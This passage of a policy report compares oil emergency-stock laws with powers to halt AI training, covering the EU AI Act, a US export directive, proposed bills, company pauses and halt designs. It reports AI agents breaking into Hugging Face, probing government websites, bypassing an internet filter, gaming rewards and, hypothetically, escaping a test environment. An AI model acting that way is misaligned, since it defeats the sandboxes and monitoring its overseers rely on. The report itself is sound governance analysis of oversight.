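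Countries also had different mixes of crude and refined products to release. In the IEA's regional figures from mid-March, refined products made up 68% of Europe's contribution, while the Americas offered only crude. Crude has to be processed at a refinery with spare capacity before drivers can use it, so stock releases ordered on the same day can reach drivers weeks apart.

Legal preparation still matters, because a government without a release procedure has to write one during the crisis. After legal checks completed in September 2015, the European Commission concluded that most member states had not fully implemented Article 20, which requires such procedures. It decided to wait for the directive's evaluation before pursuing those states. The supporting study by Trinomics covered release procedures in Austria, Cyprus, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom, but no major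 disruption had tested the directive by then. Spain and Germany had used their procedures in 2022, which probably helped them act within nine days in March 2026.

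## What powers exist in 2026 to stop private AI training

Oil stocks laws name an official who can act in a crisis and set out the procedure. There is no equivalent for a halt order, a binding instruction to temporarily stop specified AI training or other computing. As of December 2026, the EU can make a company withdraw an AI model from its market, and the American government has used export rules to cut off access to two models. But neither has a law that clearly allows it to stop a company from training a new model. The halts in 2026 were the AI companies' own decisions.

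### Who would receive a halt order

Some AI developers own the data centres where they train their models. Others rent chips from a cloud company, which may itself lease the building from a landlord. The same data centre may also serve many other customers.

The developer is usually the best recipient of an order to stop training, because it knows which jobs belong to the training run and can stop them without losing work. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account or switch off its machines, but it often can't tell what the customer is computing. A landlord can only cut the power, which would stop every customer in the building.

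The customer may also be in another country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. If a government sent halt orders only to developers on its own territory, it would miss foreign customers of its cloud companies, so it would also need legal power over those companies.

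### What stopping a training run involves

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, over weeks or months on thousands of chips at once. Stopping a run takes four steps:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint, a file with the parameters, the training program's working data and the run's place in the training material.
2. The software that assigns work to the chips ends the run's jobs.
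3. The developer or cloud company blocks restarts by suspending accounts and turning off the tools that resume failed jobs automatically.
4. Someone checks the result against chip logs and electricity use.

Developers routinely save and end training jobs, because chips fail often in large runs and the work must be resumable. If a model has a trillion parameters and its checkpoint takes 12 bytes for each, the file is 12 terabytes, which a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second can save in two minutes. Even a sudden power cut would normally destroy only the work done since the last checkpoint.

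Developers sometimes discard training on purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. The company resumed from a checkpoint that predated the problem, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Blocking restarts is harder because anyone with a copy of the checkpoint and enough chips can continue the run elsewhere. A halt order therefore has to cover the checkpoint as well as the machines.

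The direct cost to the owner is idle equipment. If a run uses 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a halt costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. An owner that can use the chips for other work, such as serving customers, loses less. The delay to the next product may cost more than the idle chips, but is much harder to estimate.

### What the EU can require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can proceed as follows:

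1. It asks the provider for documents and information, and states its purpose and a deadline (European Commission's *Article 91*).
2. It evaluates the model, if necessary with independent experts and access to the source code (European Commission's *Article 92*).
3. Its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, broadly a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission can make that offer binding.
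4. It requests measures under Article 93.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that an AI model's provider comply with its basic duties under the Act, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, so the Commission could in principle request the most severe measure first.

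Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. These normally include at least 10 working days to comment before a decision, except in urgent cases.

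These powers do not clearly cover a model that is still in training. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model also implies that someone is supplying it, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Act can arguably be read more widely. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, and they may learn this before training ends. Under one of the Act's recitals, they should also manage such risks throughout a model's life. If a company already sells a model and is training it further, the Commission might request a halt to that training to reduce the risk. But the company would have a good case for challenging the request in court, because the Act never mentions stopping a training run.

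Article 93 covers the owner of a data centre only if the owner is also a provider, meaning that it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. The Commission therefore cannot use the article to order a cloud company to cut off a customer. The article also does not cover a developer that sells nothing in the EU.

### What American law allows

Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI by July 2026, so AI was governed only by state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Congress has not passed a framework since.

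California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most advanced models, but these mainly concern transparency, audits and reports of serious incidents. California came closer to a halt power in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down training and finished models. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* proposes that California update its current law, SB 53, to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training. Officials could use this monitoring to judge when a halt is needed, but the change wouldn't let them order one.

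The Trump administration has moved away from compulsory controls. Executive Order 14409 says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models, as quoted in California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. On 29 September 2026 the president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

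The federal government has nevertheless shut down access to a private company's models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*.

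The government did not publish the order or name its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often done this for chip exports to China, but never this broadly.

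An export order is a poor tool for stopping training. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so a company could in principle keep training a model in the United States with American staff. Losing its foreign engineers might slow the training, but officials would have to justify the order by the risk of giving foreigners access, even if they were worried about the training itself.

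### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Running a model is called inference, and the model has to run to attempt the tasks, so stopping inference in a research cluster also stops this kind of training.

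OpenAI described its halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Later, tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. | Its models gained access to real computer systems during outside tests. |
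| What stopped | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access; reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; the riskier reinforcement learning tasks |
| What kept running | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, products for customers | Less risky reinforcement learning, products for customers |
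| How long | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, and until 28 August for the largest run | Several weeks for reinforcement learning, less for internal tests |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Stopping was much quicker than restarting. OpenAI halted the riskiest research runs immediately after learning of the Hugging Face incident, then examined each type of work separately before resuming it. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs still had not been moved to more secure systems. Anthropic had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August, but some tasks still needed human review.

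OpenAI now has an internal rule for fast halts. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A run could therefore stop about an hour after detection. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers.

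An AI company can take days to notice a security incident. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026). A government that relies on companies' reports would learn of an incident even later.

OpenAI said that the new security measures had cost a great deal, but gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes the idle chips and the delay to Astra, which a spokesperson described as "a certain number of weeks".

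Nobody outside the companies ordered these halts. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because its own safety framework required it to, and voluntarily informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The companies' accounts do not mention any outside check that the runs had stopped.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a company has paused. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's, though Anthropic had said little about its size.

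Anthropic had already tried a milder measure in April, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and removed those until its staff had fixed them. A regulator could order a similar freeze to stop a company from adding new kinds of training, while letting it keep its chips running.

### OpenAI's broader pause in September

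On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter that limited its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training, testing and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

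This pause appears to have been broader than the summer one, although OpenAI's wording does not rule out that work without tools continued. The company again made the decision itself. It set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

### American bills that would create a halt power

Three bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would give the federal government clearer powers. None had become law by the beginning of December.

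| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | The law itself imposes a pause, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence then takes over |
| Condition | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident has occurred | None for the initial pause |
| Does it cover training? | Yes | It does not name training | Yes |
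| Length | Up to 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which is renewable | No fixed limit | Until the department has its staff and safety rules |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison for some reckless violations |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a halt order. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the secretary suspend all or part of a company's development, release or internal use of a model. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and would also bind affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and helped the company violate it. This would probably include a cloud company that kept supplying chips for a run it knew the secretary had suspended. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover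 modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning a copy.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could issue a provisional order without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The company could then ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could also go to a federal court in Washington. The largest developers would have to hire independent inspectors, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

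In the example of 100,000 rented chips, the maximum fine of $10 million a day is more than twice the cost of leaving them idle. A company might still pay if it thought a few weeks' lead over its competitors was worth several hundred million dollars, which may be why the bill also makes wilful violations a crime. PolicyRisk puts the maximum prison term at 10 years.

An order requires a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would learn about many smaller incidents but could act only on large ones. For example, a company would have to report that a model had escaped its control, but the secretary could stop the training only after finding that a catastrophe was possible and imminent.

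The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) lets the secretary order a company to stop inference, cut off users or shut a system down, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers companies that offer the system to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises the question of whether the bill would have applied to it.

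Its rules on checking compliance are more detailed. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

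The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop far more work. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above 10²⁵ operations during the initial pause. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new department could afterwards order dangerous systems to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative.

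The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves these bills' chances. But President Trump can veto them, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author.

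### Proposals for a coordinated halt

A halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to be able to do for an international halt, including tracking where AI chips are, monitoring what their owners use them for and controlling the production of new ones. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI.

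The institute followed this in November 2025 with a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. Governments would therefore know where the chips were before they had to halt their use, much as the 2009 directive makes states keep a register of their oil. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

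Anthropic describes the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" as a call for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, and says that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. The company wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this coordination as soon as possible. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, since rivals that agree to slow down risk breaking it. A government order would avoid that problem, but the letter gives no one the power to issue one.

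### The case against halt powers

The most common objection is international competition. The Standard cites critics of the ban bill who warn that slowing American development could weaken the country's position. The Trump administration likewise favours domestic innovation and few regulatory barriers. This objection is strong against a long halt in one country but weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily while its competitors kept working.

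Anthropic objected to how the government used its power in the June directive. The company argued that the weakness in Fable 5 was minor and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

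A government could also use a halt order to punish a company it dislikes. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. This is unproven, but hard to rule out when an order is unpublished and gives no reasons. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the danger by requiring the government to state the basis for every order, and by making the Act's procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

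Shutting down a model can also harm people who depend on it. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The risk of such harm is much smaller for a model still in training, which has no customers yet. A power limited to training would be easier to justify than one that covered models already in use, but it would not have addressed the weakness the government believed it had found in Fable 5.

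## Which oil stock designs suit orders to AI compute owners

An oil release puts more fuel on the market, whereas a halt order takes computing away from its owner, so a halt law can borrow only part of European states' oil rules. Fuel rationing is the closer model for the order itself. The stock laws are more useful for preparation, because they require companies to register, report and accept inspections before a crisis begins.

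### Where oil and compute differ

Nobody can store computing time the way a state stores oil in normal years to use in a crisis, because an hour in which a chip stands idle can't be used later. A government that wants to halt AI training therefore has no reserve to draw on and has to interrupt work in progress.

Another difference is that a company that sells emergency oil receives the market price, while one that idles its chips loses income and perhaps its lead over competitors. Spain, Britain and Sweden lower companies' stockholding duties and rely on the companies to sell, because selling is often profitable. This method has no counterpart for AI because an owner gains nothing by idling busy chips, so a government has to order the halt or pay for it.

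Partial compliance also achieves less in a compute halt than in an oil release. If companies deliver 90% of the promised oil, drivers get 90% of the relief, whichever companies supply it. But the danger from AI training may be as great as before if nine developers stop and a tenth continues a dangerous run, and the tenth also gains on the others.

Oil is easier to check than computing because an inspector can measure the level in a tank without relying on the owner. Cloud companies already track computing use in detail, by the chip-hour (World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, 2026). But the companies hold these records themselves, and the records show how much computing a customer used, not necessarily what it was for.

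An electricity meter provides a separate check, but only on total power use. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A developer uses 60,000 for training and 40,000 to serve customers. If it switches off the training chips, the load falls from 140 megawatts to 56. The meter would show that drop, but not whether the developer had moved some of the training to the other 40,000 chips. Inspectors have a similar problem with emergency oil in a shared tank. A total shutdown would be much easier to verify, but would also cut off the customers.

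The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* divides emergency measures into those that increase supply and those that reduce demand. A halt order resembles the second kind. Like a driving ban, it burdens everyone who obeys it, and it needs exemptions. A government could exempt the chips that run hospital software, just as it might protect fuel for ambulances.

### What others have compared with AI compute

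The closest published comparison with oil is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses a "compute reserve" whose operator would speed up or slow the flow of new chips into the economy. The paper cites America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve and the oil exporters' group OPEC as signs that such a body is feasible. But the reserve would not affect chips that companies already have, so it could not stop a training run.

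*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens the same idea to a central bank. It expresses doubt about using compute controls to regulate AI domestically, because governments have so far used them to deny chips to foreign adversaries.

Most other proposals compare AI with weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" and draw on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons, but also on tax collection. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds the Montreal Protocol, which banned gases that damage the ozone layer. The speaker warns that an AI treaty would not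 be routine, even with such precedents.

The uranium comparison suits a policy of keeping chips away from hostile states. Oil law deals with law-abiding companies that own an ordinary commercial good, which the state needs to control for a few weeks or months. No one seems to have published a comparison of an AI halt with the IEA's collective actions or with European stock laws. The assessment of designs below is therefore original analysis, based on how the oil laws have worked and on assumed figures. No government is known to have tried these designs on AI compute.

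| Design | Speed | Force against an unwilling owner | Verification | Cost to the state | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body owns the chips | Immediate for its own chips | None over other owners | Simple, since it runs the machines | Billions of dollars | High, because developers depend on the state for computing |
| Public body can switch chips off remotely | Minutes | Very strong, unless someone bypasses the switch | Strong | High and uncertain | Very high, because one stolen key could stop an industry |
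| Standing duty on owners | Hours, with practice | Weak unless someone can order a halt | Good | Low | Low |
| Contracts to idle chips | About a day | Weak | Good for the chips under contract | High during a halt | Low |
| Levy that funds compensation | No direct effect | Weak | Needs reliable logs | Low, since owners pay | Moderate, because owners may make false claims |
| Power granted in advance | Same day | Strong within the state's territory | None by itself | Low | Moderate or high, depending on its limits |

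### A public body that owns or controls the chips

An AI equivalent of Germany's EBV would have to own the chips that developers train on, since idling other chips would not stop their training. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including a share of the building, 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion. That many chips might be enough for one large training run, whereas the EBV owes €2.1 billion for Germany's entire oil stock. The state would also lose rent whenever it ordered a halt, which would discourage it from ordering one.

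Remote control would make the purchase unnecessary. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically once they exceed a threshold. But Barnett and colleagues give controls built into chips their lowest rating for readiness, which means that no working prototype exists. They see no technological hurdle to inspections, tracking chip shipments or data-centre controls such as kill switches. A government could therefore have kill switches in data centres long before it could have controls built into chips.

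A central switch would be an attractive target. Stealing the EBV's oil would require trucks and pumps, but someone who stole the switch's credentials could stop an industry from abroad. A safer design would have data centre staff operate the switch after checking an order signed by two separate authorities. This might delay a halt by an hour.

### A standing duty on owners

A standing duty like those in oil stock law could apply to compute owners above a certain size. It could have five parts:

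- **A register.** Owners report the location, number and type of their chips, and who their largest customers are. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.
- **A named contact.** Someone must be able to receive an order at any hour. The American directive of June 2026 reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.
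- **A tested stop procedure.** *Taking control* (2023) proposed that governments simulate a high-risk scenario every few months to make sure they can halt training runs.
- **Inspection.** Owners keep logs that inspectors can compare with electricity use.
- **Penalties.** These apply to false entries and missed drills as well as to defying a halt.

Four two-hour drills a year would take up only about 0.1% of a chip's time. They should include partial stops, because owners may find these harder than stopping everything. In June Anthropic cut off every customer to comply with a directive. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive covered only foreign nationals. A company that had practised separating its users might have been able to keep serving some of them.

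Inspectors would need to arrive within a day to check a 30-day compute halt, whereas British officials planned to check physical oil stocks every five years. Chatham House (2026) warns that governments lack the computing resources and technical expertise to evaluate AI companies' systems independently, and often lack the legal authority to make the companies disclose information. A regulator would have to hire and train its inspectors before issuing the first order.

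The duty should not cover everyone who owns a few chips. German oil importers won a court case because parliament had given small companies a burden that suited large ones, and a university with a small cluster would have a similar complaint.

### Contracts to idle chips on demand

The AI counterpart of a ticket would be an idling contract, which would give a government agency the right to have another company idle its chips. The agency would pay a small standby fee in normal times and compensate the company for lost rent during a halt. Grid operators already pay some large electricity users to cut their consumption at short notice, but no cloud company or AI developer seems to have sold such a contract for halting training.

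At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, idling 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million. According to the Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), $2 was about what Nvidia's H100 chip rented for in January 2026. Prices have risen since, and newer chips cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the prices for 28 November, from which the cost of a halt follows:

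| Chip | Rent per hour | 100,000 chips for a day | 100,000 chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $4.8 million | $144 million |
| H100 | $2.95 | $7.1 million | $212 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | $16.5 million | $495 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $22.8 million | $685 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $781 million |

Even the H100 has no single rental price. In mid-October an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its rate to $4.50 that month, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reported. Idling 100,000 H100s for 30 days would cost the agency between $197 million and $324 million, depending on which of these prices it had to pay.

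Rents also change too fast for a fixed payment. The B200 rented for just under $5 an hour in January, and a payment fixed at that rate would have covered only about half the rent by November. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H200 rents had risen by 160% since January. The payment should therefore follow a published index.

Fixed fines have the same weakness. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million per violation per day is more than the daily rent on 100,000 H100s, but less than half the daily rent on 100,000 B200s. A halt law could instead tie fines to the market price, as France does for missing oil, for example by charging several times the hourly rent for each hour a chip runs illegally.

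A cloud company might well accept an idling contract, because it makes its money from rent and has little reason to care who pays. Idling 100,000 H100s for 30 days would also save it about $8 million on electricity, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. For Nebius, which had revenue of $582 million in the second quarter of 2026, the payment for idling that many chips would slightly exceed an average month's revenue.

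The company's customers and lenders pose a harder problem. Customers could sue over lost service or move to a competitor, so their contracts would have to allow for a halt. In July, Nebius raised about $775 million in loans backed by its chips and by customers' promised payments. Its lenders would want to be sure that the agency's money replaced those payments in full.

A developer in a race has more to lose than rent. Suppose being first with a new model is worth $1 billion in extra profit, and stopping for 30 days on its own cuts a developer's chance of being first from 60% to 30%. The developer loses $300 million on average, on top of the cost of the idle chips, so an agency that offers only the rent will not persuade it to stop.

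If all of a developer's competitors stop for the same 30 days, its chance might stay at 60%, and the rent could be enough. But voluntary contracts can't guarantee that they all stop, because each developer would do best if the others signed and it did not.

Companies would also be most willing to offer chips they barely use. A ticket on oil that the seller would have kept anyway still reserves usable oil, but idling an old H100 in a half-empty data centre doesn't stop a training run on B300s elsewhere. The agency's contracts would therefore have to specify which customers' work to suspend, not just how many chips to idle.

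### A levy that pays for halts

A levy on chip-hours, modelled on the EBV's levy on fuel, could compensate owners for a halt and pay for inspectors from the start.

Suppose companies in a country run 2 million H100s, and the government expects to idle 100,000 of them for 30 days once every five years. A levy on every chip-hour over those five years would cover the $212 million cost at about a quarter of a cent an hour, less than 0.1% of the rent. Even if the halt covered half the country's chips, the levy would be about 2.4 cents an hour, or 0.8% of the rent.

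The fund should compensate owners only for chips they were using in the weeks before the order, or some would claim for machines that were idle anyway. A company whose safety failure caused the halt should receive nothing, because paying it would reward carelessness. The fund also should not pay for a lost lead over competitors, which nobody could measure and which a simultaneous halt would mostly preserve.

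German courts did not require compensation for the oil importers' stockholding duty or for the temporary trusteeship over Rosneft's subsidiaries. So the best reason to compensate compute owners is practical, because an owner who recovers the rent has less reason to hide chips or fight the order in court. As with the EBV, the companies that pay the levy could have a say in how the fund spends it, but the government should decide whether to order a halt.

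### A power granted in advance

Someone must have the legal authority to order a halt, even if the register is good and the fund is large. Chatham House examined responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones. The US government's use of export rules against Anthropic fits this pattern.

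The urgent route in Germany's law on oil stocks is a useful model, but its limit of six months is far too long for a halt order. An oil release offers companies fuel they may decline, while a halt costs owners money every day and could undo a developer's lead. A halt law could instead work as follows:

1. The law names one minister and sets the conditions, such as credible evidence that a model in training could cause serious harm.
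2. The minister can order a halt of up to 14 days at once, and can skip the hearing if a warning would let the company defeat the order.
3. The order covers the training jobs, copies of the checkpoint and any attempt to restart the run elsewhere, including through subsidiaries.
4. The company receives written reasons with the order and can go to court within days, but must comply in the meantime.
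5. A longer halt needs the consent of parliament or another independent body, and every halt has an expiry date.

A fourteen-day limit is a compromise. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer than that in the summer of 2026, so some safety problems would need an extension. Because the order expires, the minister must prove the case again to extend it. This protection is weaker if extensions become routine.

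This power works best together with the standing duty. With the duty in place, officials know whom to contact and the company knows how to stop, and the power lets officials order it to do so. Idling contracts and a levy would make a halt less costly for owners, but neither can replace an order.

### One halt order under two designs

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are each training a model on 100,000 H100s. Alder and Birch rent their chips from cloud companies, while Cedar owns its data centre. During a test, Alder's model breaks out of its secure environment. The other two models are similar, so at noon on a Monday the governments concerned agree that all three developers should stop for 30 days.

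With a standing duty and a power granted in advance, the halt could go like this:

1. **Monday, 3 pm.** The minister signs an urgent order. This is where political hesitation could stop everything, as it delayed some oil releases in 2026.
2. **4 pm.** Officials send the order to the named contacts at the three developers and the two cloud companies. They will miss any chips that a developer rents through a subsidiary and has left out of the register.
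3. **By 8 pm.** The developers save their checkpoints and end the jobs, and the cloud companies block restarts. An employee could still copy a checkpoint to another country first.
4. **Tuesday morning.** Inspectors compare the logs with the electricity meters and record where the copies of each checkpoint are. Cedar might hide some training among the chips that serve its customers.
5. **Day 14.** The order lapses unless the independent body extends it to the full 30 days. The body might refuse before Alder has fixed the fault, or agree without examining the evidence.

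Under idling contracts, the agency can act only where it has a seller. It has signed contracts with the two cloud companies, but Cedar refused:

1. **Monday, 3 pm.** The agency calls on its contracts. It needs no minister, but has nothing to send to Cedar.
2. **4 pm.** The cloud companies give Alder and Birch a day's notice. If the rental agreements do not allow a suspension, either developer could ask a court to block it, or use the day to move its run to another cloud company.
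3. **Tuesday, 4 pm.** The cloud companies switch off 200,000 chips. Verification is fairly simple, because whole halls go dark and the agency can check the meters before it pays.
4. **Day 30.** The agency has paid about $425 million. Cedar has trained throughout and gained a month on both competitors.

The agency has paid in full for a halt, but one of the three dangerous runs has continued. If the three had been oil companies, two thirds of the promised barrels would have provided two thirds of the relief.

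The timing between countries matters for the same reason. Germany and Sweden carried out the IEA decision of March 2026 two weeks apart. If a halt had the same gap, a developer in the slower country would gain two weeks. An agreement to halt would need a common starting hour, unlike the IEA's pledge.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers another sequence, in which the United States halts first and uses its lead to negotiate with other countries. Halting first would give more time and show other governments that the United States took the danger seriously. This approach makes sense only if the lead lasts longer than the negotiations.

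### When the chips are in another country

A state that stores oil for another EU member must not obstruct the oil's release. A similar duty for AI would bar the host state from ordering a cloud company to continue a run that had been ordered to stop, and from blocking inspectors or access to logs.

This is not always enough for a halt. A government can order a developer on its own territory to stop a run on chips abroad, and the country hosting the chips doesn't need to act. But if the developer is also abroad and refuses, the training continues unless the host country intervenes. An agreement would therefore have to oblige each host country to enforce the others' orders on its own territory, or at least to make its cloud companies suspend the run. A shared register like the XEOS platform would help.

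The American rule of November 2026 on remote access shows how a country that controls chip technology can act without the host country. It requires a licence before a data centre anywhere provides more than a set amount of computing power, about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA, to companies based in China and certain other countries. Chips already installed abroad can become subject to the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

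The rule is a poor tool for an emergency. Companies that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a training run could finish before the deadline. The rule also depends mainly on who the customer is, not on whether the training is dangerous.

Its legal basis may not be secure either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. The department had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A host government or a cloud company might cite this history to resist a halt that relied on the same authority.

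### Overreach, false alarms and flight

Critics of state power have a strong case. A minister who can stop a training run can threaten a company for political reasons, and the threat may work even if the minister never issues an order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in *Lawfare*, describes a "de facto" American licensing system for AI models, based on a framework that the Trump administration had not published by mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

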